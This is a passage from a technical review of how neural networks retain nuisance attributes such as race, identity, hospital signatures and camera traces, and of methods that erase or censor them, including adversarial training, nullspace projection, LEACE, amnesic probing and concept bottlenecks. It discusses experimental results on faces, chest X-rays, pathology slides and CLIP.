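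One network learned to classify faces in the UTKFace dataset by gender. Its features predicted a person's race with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 42.5 percent for always guessing the most common race. Features from another gender classifier, trained on the FaceScrub dataset, identified which of 500 people was pictured with 34 percent accuracy, compared with 1.4 percent for guessing.

To show that the attributes were unrelated to the tasks, Song and Shmatikov report Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Their values lie between 0.033 and 0.149 for six datasets, and the measure does not apply to the seventh. Some of these values are too low. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, so identity determines gender and V should be 1. The reported 0.044 is about 1/√500, roughly what the formula gives if one divides by the larger number of categories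 instead of the smaller. Identity is therefore not strictly a nuisance attribute. But knowing the gender would only about double the chance of guessing the person, which leaves most of the 34 percent unexplained. Race is a clearer example of a nuisance attribute, because its V would stay below 0.1 even after the same correction.

The guessing rates are also odd. With 365 equally common scene types, a single guess would be right 0.27 percent of the time, but the paper gives 1.37 percent, which is 5 in 365. The reported accuracy on scene types, and perhaps on identity, may therefore be the share of cases in which the correct answer was among the readout's top five.

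The result for race held even when every face in the training set was of one race. Readouts on four such networks, each trained on a different race, scored between 60.8 and 62.0 percent on faces of all four races. As in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with only past-tense sentences, the attribute never varied during training, so there was no pressure to discard it. However, the scores were compared with guessing rather than with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much training contributed to them.

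Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data push a network towards general features. A gender classifier trained on pictures of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of pictures of 50 people. This result fits their suspicion, but the distance measures how much the representation changed, not how well it encodes identity.

### Training a network to hide an attribute

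*Censoring* means training a network so that its representation conceals a chosen attribute. The adversarial version gives the extractor f and classifier c an opponent, a second network D that tries to predict the attribute n from z:

min over f, c, max over D, of E[γ log D(n|z) − log c(y|z)]

D raises the first term by predicting the attribute well. The extractor lowers it by making the attribute hard to predict, while it and the classifier also try to keep the label predictable, and γ sets the balance. The information-theoretic version instead maximises

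I(z; y) − β I(z; x) − λ I(z; n)

which is the information bottleneck with an extra charge for the named attribute. Drop-Bottleneck, by comparison, charges for everything in the input and needs no list of attributes.

The table gives the readout's accuracy on the attribute in percent, with accuracy on the primary task in parentheses.

| Primary task | Attribute | Guessing the attribute | Uncensored | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
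| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient mortality index | age group | 16.0 | 32.5 (84.3) | 32.0 (80.2) | 26.6 (82.6) |
| Gender (UTKFace) | race | 42.5 | 62.2 (90.4) | 53.3 (90.2) | 53.3 (88.2) |
| Gender (FaceScrub) | identity | 1.4 | 33.7 (98.8) | 30.2 (97.9) | 10.6 (97.7) |
| Indoor or outdoor | scene type | 1.4 | 31.0 (91.4) | 12.6 (90.8) | 2.3 (89.8) |
| Age of a tweet's author | author | 6.9 | 38.5 (76.2) | 34.3 (58.0) | – |
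| Score of a review | author | 15.9 | 33.1 (57.8) | 27.3 (56.8) | – |
| Identity from a head | whether two heads share a photo | 68.5 | 88.0 (77.3) | 70.0 (52.0) | 82.0 (29.6) |

No method reduced the readout's accuracy to chance. The loss in primary-task accuracy varied widely. Adversarial training removed nearly half of the readout's advantage over chance on race while lowering gender accuracy by 0.2 points. On tweets, it lowered primary-task accuracy by 18 points and accuracy on the author by only 4. Raising γ did not reliably help, and on UTKFace and the reviews it made the attribute easier to read. Song and Shmatikov also found that representations that appeared censored could still leak the attribute.

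With γ = 1, censoring either fully connected layer of the FaceScrub network reduced gender accuracy by less than a point, whereas censoring a convolutional layer reduced it by 20 to 45 points. Censoring an upper layer left the lower layers largely unchanged, so they may well have retained information about the person's identity.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that for some tasks, such as recognising gender, every useful feature may also reveal race or identity. Their results are consistent with this, but also with censoring being hard to train. The trade-off isn't always severe, since removing nearly all the information about scene type lowered performance by 1.6 points.

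Censoring produces a new network, so a loss of accuracy is not evidence that the original network used the attribute. To test whether it did, the experimenter has to keep the original weights and edit the activations.

### Linear erasure

*Null It Out* (2020) describes *iterative nullspace projection*. The experimenter trains a linear readout with weights w to predict the property, then removes the part of every representation that lies along w:

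z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

The product w·z′ is now zero for every input, so this readout can no longer distinguish between values of the property. A new readout can often predict the property from another direction, so the experimenter trains one, projects out its direction, and repeats the process until new readouts do no better than always choosing the most common value.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear readout can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if z has the same mean for every value of the property. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a readout's average loss on the examples with a given value is at least the loss of its average prediction. Since the readout is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the group's mean. If all the means are equal, this prediction is the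 same for every group, so always guessing it does at least as well as the readout.

Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between z and the property. For a property with one number per input, the eraser is

r(z) = z − σ · σᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

Here μ is the mean of z, Σ is its covariance matrix, and σ is the covariance of z with the property. The factor σᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) is the best linear prediction of how far the property is from its average. LEACE subtracts this prediction along σ, the direction in which z shifts when the property changes. Nullspace projection subtracts along the readout's weights, which can point in a different direction.

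The difference matters in the earlier two-unit network, where x₂ is the nuisance. The best linear readout for x₂ has weights (−0.5, 2.5), while σ is (0, 0.4).

| | z₁, the network's output | z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before erasure | x₁ | 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ |
| One nullspace projection | x₁ + 0.077x₂ | 0.2x₁ + 0.015x₂ |
| Two nullspace projections | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | x₁ | 0.2x₁ |

LEACE removes x₂ without changing the output, which correctly shows that the network did not use x₂. The first nullspace projection makes the output depend on x₂, which it did not before. A little information about x₂ remains, and removing it with a second projection also removes x₁. An experimenter who saw only the damaged output might conclude that the network had needed x₂.

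### When a readout fails by construction

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readouts, and only the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information readouts could still recover after erasure. They applied LEACE to the representations of four vision networks, for 85 pairs of attributes in a dataset of celebrity faces. Their score is the probability that a readout ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

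On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear readout scored exactly 0.5 in every case, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear readouts averaged 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90. The eraser was designed to make linear readouts fail, but most of the information remained, so a failed linear readout is poor evidence that the information is gone.

Even a perfect readout's failure to predict the attribute can be misleading. In an example from He and colleagues, the label and the attribute are independent coin flips, and z records only whether they differ. No readout can predict the attribute from z alone better than chance, but z and the label together determine it exactly.

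### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses the information it retains. They erased a grammatical property from the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to predict words, using nullspace projection, and measured how well it still predicted words. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before the erasure.

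The experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, since any large edit can reduce accuracy. The second gave the model the true value of the erased property and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could account for the original drop.

| Property | Directions removed | Readout accuracy before erasure | Most common value | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
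| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A readout could find the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, but erasing that information slightly improved word prediction, so the word-prediction layer apparently did not depend on it. Across the six properties, readout accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085), though six data points are weak evidence.

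The experiment tests only what happens after the last layer. Earlier layers may have already used phrase boundaries, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing the boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers. A property erased early can also become readable again. When they removed the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers in the version with visible words, readouts on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers are nonlinear and can recover the property from what a linear eraser leaves behind. The network may therefore still be using a property even if erasing it early does no harm.

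The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret for a different reason. Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves very little information of any kind, and adding the correct roles back restored accuracy only to 74 percent.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a gentler alternative, *mean projection*, which removes the direction between the groups' means. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments with all three erasers. Each cell shows two word-prediction accuracies, the first after erasing the property and the second after removing the same number of random directions instead. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1.

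| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the model uses them. The other two erasers removed at most 45 directions, and with them, erasing a property always did more damage than the random control. These results support the original conclusion that the model uses all three properties, but the effect is much smaller. Erasing the coarse part of speech with LEACE reduced performance by 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

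*LEACE* also tests erasing the property at every layer in turn, to stop later layers from recovering it. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser raised the loss to 3.24. The model relies on part-of-speech information, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser.

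### Removing the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that erasure guided by a readout can fail even in favourable conditions. They assume that the representation has separate features for the task and the property, and that the property's features alone predict the property perfectly. They prove that a readout trained to separate the property's two values by the widest possible margin will still use the task features if these also help to separate the examples closest to the boundary, which can happen when the property and the task label are correlated.

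Projecting along such a readout mixes the two kinds of feature, and later projections cannot undo this. Repeating the projection enough times can erase the whole representation. Adversarial training has a related weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove that an extractor that keeps the property can defeat the adversary just as well as one that drops it, while giving the primary classifier a wider margin.

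One experiment tested nullspace projection on classifiers that had no reason to use the property, because it had the same value throughout their training data. Erasing it should not have affected their accuracy. On synthetic sentences, however, accuracy on the primary task eventually fell to 50 percent, which is chance, at every level of correlation between the property and the label. When the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of words like "never", accuracy also fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero.

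Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic sentences, when the property and label agreed in 80 percent of examples, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the property shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before any erasure. Amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that these classifiers used the property. The random-direction control might not catch this mistake, because random directions do not single out the task features as a misdirected readout does. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any eraser on a network known to ignore the property.

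LEACE does not train a readout, but correlation causes trouble for it too. He and colleagues start from an identity for a yes-or-no label and attribute:

Cov(z, n) = (average covariance within each label) + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of examples with label 1, μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of z for the two labels, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of each label's examples that have the attribute. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the label and attribute are associated, ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ, so either μ₁ and μ₀ become equal, which destroys the linear signal for the task, or z still covaries with the attribute among examples that share a label.

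In a test on 19,237 chest X-rays, using LEACE to remove an attribute reduced performance on the primary task and still left the attribute detectable. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. A collapsed lung appeared in about 88 percent of images with a tube and 11 percent of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score on the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among images with the same diagnosis, readouts that included small neural networks could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870.

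The variant by He and colleagues instead removes the covariance within each diagnosis. It kept the linear score for the diagnosis at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as LEACE did (0.767). For a randomly pasted digit, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are equal, so erasing the nuisance does not conflict with keeping the task.

### Erasing more than a linear readout can find

Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure mapped the representation into a richer space and applied a linear eraser there. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against readouts that are linear in that space. Its method trains a sequence of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence between the representation and the property. With suitable settings, this measure is zero only when the two are statistically independent. The training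 objective also rewards the encoders for keeping information about the task.

One study removed a nuisance property from representations in small steps and measured how much task accuracy fell with each step. Its method kept more accuracy than competing methods at every level of erasure. Accuracy fell less for representations from more capable language models, which seem to encode the property and the task more separately. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a better trade-off between erasure and task accuracy than competing methods, using a conditional autoencoder and no labels for the primary task.

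A general solution may not exist. *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can block every nonlinear readout of a property without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the property in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to find it first. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much other information can survive when the property is removed completely, but its guarantee applies when the data distribution is known.

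### Penalties built into training

A network can also learn from the start to keep nuisances out. *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019) does this without nuisance labels by splitting the representation in two. The first part has to predict the task label, and both parts together have to reconstruct the image, so the second part can hold the nuisance information. Penalties limit the information in the first part and its dependence on the second. On handwritten digits rotated to one of five angles, a readout of the first part identified the angle correctly 20 percent of the time, which is chance, while digit accuracy was 98 percent. With four earlier methods, three of which used angle labels, the readout was correct 34 to 39 percent of the time.

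*Concept bottleneck models* might seem to exclude nuisances by design. They have to predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, from designated parts of the representation, and they base their final answer on those parts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that a part can predict its concept and still contain anything else. They measure the surplus with the *uncertainty reduction ratio*:

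URR = [H(n|c) − H(n|c, z)] / H(n)

This is the share of the uncertainty about a nuisance n that z removes once the concepts c are known. Two neural readouts estimate the conditional entropies, one from the concepts alone and one from the concepts and z.

The task in MPI3D and Shapes3D, two datasets of simple objects, was to name an object's shape. The table gives the ratio, in percent, for nuisances unrelated to the task.

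| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 11.3 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 9.1 |
| Concept bottleneck | 7.4 ± 1.9 | 20.6 ± 3.3 |
| Concept embedding | 15.5 ± 4.2 | 40.9 ± 1.8 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 6.2 ± 1.4 | 46.4 ± 4.7 |
| Bottleneck with explicit penalty | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The standard concept bottleneck kept less nuisance information than the ordinary network, but still a good deal. Two variants each kept more than the ordinary network on one dataset, though the margins of error make these differences uncertain. The difference was clearer on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the concept embedding model had a ratio of 27.2 and the ordinary network 19.8, but the nuisances there were correlated with the label.

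The explicit penalty uses a small function to predict each part of the representation from its concept alone. Training penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the actual value, so variation that the concept doesn't explain adds to the loss. Even at its weakest setting, the penalty brought the ratio for unrelated nuisances to zero, and the network still named the shape correctly 92.7 percent of the time on MPI3D and always on Shapes3D. These zeros depend on the neural readouts, but the method also adds noise to the representation, which makes it less likely that a faint trace remains undetected.

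The strongest setting also removed nuisances that helped with the task, and accuracy fell to 25 and 30 percent. The concepts alone were evidently not enough to identify the shape, so the standard concept bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy must have depended on other information. On CIFAR-10, the same setting lowered the ratio only to 17.6, compared with 18.5 for the standard concept bottleneck.

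## What models trained on real data keep

In Occluded CIFAR, the experimenters paired digits with objects at random, but nobody can randomly assign a patient's race, the hospital that prepared a tissue slide or the camera that took a photograph. These properties may be related to the label, to one another and to things nobody recorded, so readouts, maps and removal tests are harder to interpret on real data.

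### Race in medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally assume they cannot do themselves. The study used patients' self-reported race, which it defines as a social category, not a biological one. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks achieved an AUC (area under the curve, a ranking score on which guessing gets 0.5) of 0.97 to 0.99. They still scored at least 0.91 on collections they had not trained on.

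These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows that X-rays contain information about race, but not that a network trained to detect disease retains it. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues tested retention directly in *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, to detect disease in the MIMIC-CXR collection, froze it, and trained a new output layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. With a network trained to recognise individual patients, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.90.

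The obvious confounds seem to explain little of this. A predictor given only a patient's body-mass index scored 0.55, and one given only the diagnoses scored 0.57 or 0.61, depending on the collection. Predictors that combined age, sex, disease and body build scored at most 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density left the image networks at about 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnosis-only scores suggest, although balancing a dataset often makes it smaller, which could also lower the score.

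The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to depend on confounders.

### Why the maps could not locate race

Gichoya and colleagues looked for the part of an X-ray that reveals race. They made Grad-CAM maps, and five radiologists examined them, but no region consistently explained the predictions. They then covered the highlighted regions and ran the same network again. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above (the preprint reported a figure above 0.86). Some of the fall may be unrelated to race, since the network had not been trained on X-rays with rectangles missing.

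Banerjee and colleagues also divided each X-ray into a 3×3 grid and trained new networks on the altered pictures. With any one cell blanked out, the AUC for White patients against all others was 0.90 or 0.91. With only one cell visible, it depended on the cell:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

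Each of these networks trained on altered pictures, so the grid shows where in an X-ray the information is. Covering part of a trained network's input instead tests which parts that network uses.

The cells also seem to contain much of the same information. If their evidence were independent and the scores followed normal distributions, combining all nine would give an AUC above 0.99. The networks with eight cells reached only about 0.91.

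A spatial map works well for a pasted digit because the digit covers a small, known area. The experimenter can move the digit and check that the bright patch follows. For race, an accurate map might be moderately bright almost everywhere, but a map that combines the noise of many outputs can look the same.

Networks may also recognise race from texture or contrast across the whole image, rather than from features at particular positions. They could still recognise it after a filter removed so much coarse structure that radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. They also did well when a filter removed fine detail, until the blur became obvious. A map of positions cannot distinguish texture or contrast from other properties of the same pixels.

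### Whether disease detectors use race

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated the frozen-network test with more comparisons, using 127,118 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. All the networks were DenseNet-121s. The table gives the AUC for each group.

| What the frozen network trained on | White | Asian | Black |
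| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as accurately from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from one trained to detect disease. The score is therefore not evidence that disease training taught the network anything about race, although all four representations contain the information.

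Glocker and colleagues use an example about colours and shapes to explain why successfully reading information from a network's features does not show that the network uses it. Suppose the network's output for colour depends on the sum of two features, x₁ + x₂, while shape depends on their difference, x₁ − x₂. A new output layer can identify the shape perfectly from the same features, though shape has no bearing on colour. They liken the readout to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

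To look for signs that the disease network used race or sex, they plotted the directions along which its representations vary most. The main direction separated healthy from sick patients, and neither race nor sex formed a visible pattern. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its main direction separated the sexes, the second separated patients by disease, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. This network detected disease about as well as the original, which suggests that race added little useful information.

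*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applies the same kind of plot to a *foundation model*, a large pretrained network that others reuse for their own tasks. The plot shows larger differences by sex and race for the foundation model than for an ordinary network trained to detect disease.

Unequal performance across racial groups can also be misleading evidence that a network uses race. Glocker and colleagues chose a threshold at which 20 percent of all sick patients wrongly received a "no finding" result. The rate was 23 percent for Black patients, but it fell to 20 percent when the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and the frequency of disease. The disparity therefore probably came from the make-up of the test set. A gap remained for fluid around the lungs, where the network detected 72 percent of cases in Black patients and 78 percent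 in White patients. The use of race could explain this gap, but so could mislabelled X-rays or too few Black patients in the training data.

A removal test provides more direct evidence. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Yeonsu Kim, Yangwon Kim and colleagues (2026) froze six foundation models and trained linear classifiers on their representations to detect ten findings in 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They then subtracted the part of each representation that a linear regression could predict from a patient attribute, and retrained the classifiers.

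| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Fall in AUC for the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the least readable of the three, but removing it reduced performance by far the most. This makes sense because heart failure often comes with an enlarged heart and fluid in the chest, which were both among the findings. Across all 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained about half the variation in how much performance fell.

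Yeonsu Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after removing the linear signal for race, so the tiny fall in AUC measures how well new classifiers can do without that signal. The original classifiers may still have used it. Overall AUC can also hide a shift that affects one group.

The information also remained, since a small neural network could still read race from the edited representations with an AUC of 0.91. The subtraction may have added information about race, because it uses each patient's recorded race. Suppose a unit is 1 for 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, and 0 for everyone else. Subtracting each group's average leaves 0.3 or −0.7 in the first group and 0.7 or −0.3 in the second. Both averages are now zero, so a linear readout fails, but each of the four values occurs in only one group and therefore identifies it exactly. LEACE avoids this problem because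 it computes its edit from the representation alone.

A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking for the five attributes tested, so the ranking does not seem to be an artefact of the linear method. Heart failure again had one of the two largest effects, about five times those of sex and race.

Other researchers compare networks to look for signs that an encoded attribute affects predictions. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether fairness gets worse as a network encodes an attribute more strongly. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex can be read from networks trained to detect disease in X-rays, eye scans and skin images, and links this to gaps between groups. But in Yeonsu Kim and colleagues' experiment, the network that depended least on race had one of the largest racial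 gaps in AUC (0.083), and one of the two that depended most on race had the smallest (0.056).

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from scans of thin, stained slices of tissue. Laboratories use different dyes, procedures and scanners, so each hospital's slides have a recognisable look. Foundation models for pathology learn from very large numbers of these scans, and other researchers then train diagnostic classifiers on the models' frozen representations. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) reports that distances between image patches in such representations depended mainly on hospital signatures, though its datasets were small and differed unusually sharply between hospitals.

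de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. Linear readouts identified the centre with 93 to 99 percent accuracy and the cancer type with 69 to 83 percent. Always guessing the most common answer would give 25 percent on either task. The two results are not directly comparable, however, because some patches may not contain enough tissue to identify the cancer.

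De Jong and colleagues also wanted to know which property matters more in the layout of the representation. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbours and computed the *robustness index*:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2, 0.93 for UNI2-h and 1.2 for Virchow2, the only model above 1.

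A representation that ignored the centre and grouped patches perfectly by cancer would have an index of about 4, because about a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. De Jong and colleagues write that the index would be infinite. Each slide also supplied ten patches, and neighbours from the same slide count in both the same-cancer and same-centre totals, which pulls the index towards 1.

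A linear readout can identify the hospital even when the index is high, as it did 95.7 percent of the time from Virchow2's representation. The index measures which property dominates distances, so shrinking the directions that encode the hospital would raise the index even if a readout could still recover the hospital from them. Label-free maps depend on scale in the same way.

To test whether a classifier uses the hospital signature, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of one that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. If the hospital had no influence, about 20 percent of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would come from the same hospital as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest ones did, which is good evidence that the classifier depends on the signature. Linear classifiers tended to fail on the same patches. This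 is weaker evidence that they depend on it too, since a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both kinds of classifier.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). In the first results, as summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 for robustness, and models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the representations did not fully prevent losses of accuracy across centres. The published study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that better models and later corrections reduce these errors without eliminating them.

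### Traces of cameras and image processing

General-purpose vision models also retain information about how a picture was taken and processed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. They found that the similarity between the representations of two pictures depends on the camera model and on processing such as JPEG compression, as well as on content.

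Retained camera information can change the results of an image search. Suppose a match in breed adds 0.05 to the similarity of two dog photographs, and a match in camera adds 0.10. A search with a photograph of a spaniel would then rank a photograph of a terrier from the same camera above one of a spaniel from a different camera. This can only happen if the collection contains other pictures taken with the same camera.

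Compression is easier to study than camera model because an experimenter can assign compression levels to photographs at random, which makes the level a strict nuisance, like the pasted digit. People with professional cameras may photograph different subjects from people with phones, so some of the information about the camera may really be about content. Neither property need have a particular location in the picture, so a spatial map would have the same problem as with race.

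### Explaining why two representations are similar

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for similar behaviour in networks trained without task labels. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

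Their main tool, *BiLRP*, explains the inner product of two representations by dividing it among pairs of features, one from each picture. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each unit k of the representation, LRP divides the unit's activation among the pixels of the first picture, and does the same for the second. Multiplying these shares and adding over the units gives a score for pixel i of picture x and pixel j of picture x′:

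Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢᵏ(x) · Rⱼᵏ(x′)

If the shares of each unit add up to its activation, the pair scores add up to the similarity ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩.

In the trained two-unit network, for example, z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree on the wanted variable x₁ and differ on the nuisance x₂. Their representations are (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.2), which have a dot-product similarity of 0.88.

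| | x₁ of the second input | x₂ of the second input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ of the first input | 1.04 | −0.08 |
| x₂ of the first input | 0.08 | −0.16 |

The −0.16 entry is negative because the inputs differ in the nuisance, which makes them less similar. If the second input were also (1, 1), that entry would be +0.16 and the similarity would be 1.36. The rows would then sum to 1.12 and 0.24, the scores from label-free importance. Like label-free importance, BiLRP therefore depends on the size of the activations, but it also shows which features of one picture match which features of the other.

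Two pictures of 224×224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues add up the scores within patches and draw lines only between the patches that contribute most.

### Printed text on COVID scans

They first applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID. A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's frozen representation averaged 88.6 percent accuracy over the two classes. But it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40 percent of the healthy patients in the GitHub collection, and in none of those from the NIH.

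For pairs of COVID scans, the strongest BiLRP lines connected the printed text on one scan to that on the other. LRP maps of the classifier also highlighted the text. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to differences in annotation between the two collections. Nearly all the negative training scans came from the NIH, so the classifier could learn to associate NIH-style markings with the absence of COVID. Scans of healthy patients in the GitHub collection lacked those markings.

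The explanation is plausible, but the sample is small. The 40 percent figure reflects ten errors in 25 scans, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 61 percent. All the COVID scans came from GitHub, so other differences between the collections could also have contributed. Removing the text and checking whether the errors disappeared would be a stronger test.

### Logos, fish and a repair

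Kauffmann and colleagues did run such a test on everyday photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a printed logo in the corner. For pictures of fish, CLIP and two other networks trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then tested the classifiers on truck pictures with a logo added to each, and on a rebalanced set of fish pictures that all contained people. The table gives accuracy in percent.

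| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP after repair | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The repair removed the most text-responsive feature maps (channels) from an early layer of CLIP and restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the logo. Together, the two interventions are strong evidence that the classifier used the text, because adding text changed its answers and removing the text channels largely prevented the change. The repaired representation may still contain some information about the logo, since the experiment measured only accuracy on trucks.

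The fish test is less convincing because it uses different pictures instead of edited versions of the same ones. Fish may be harder to identify when someone is holding them. The network trained with labels lost 2.0 points, which roughly indicates the size of this effect. Barlow Twins lost much more, 7.5 points, but SimCLR lost 3.6 and CLIP lost 2.7, which are closer to the labeled network's loss.

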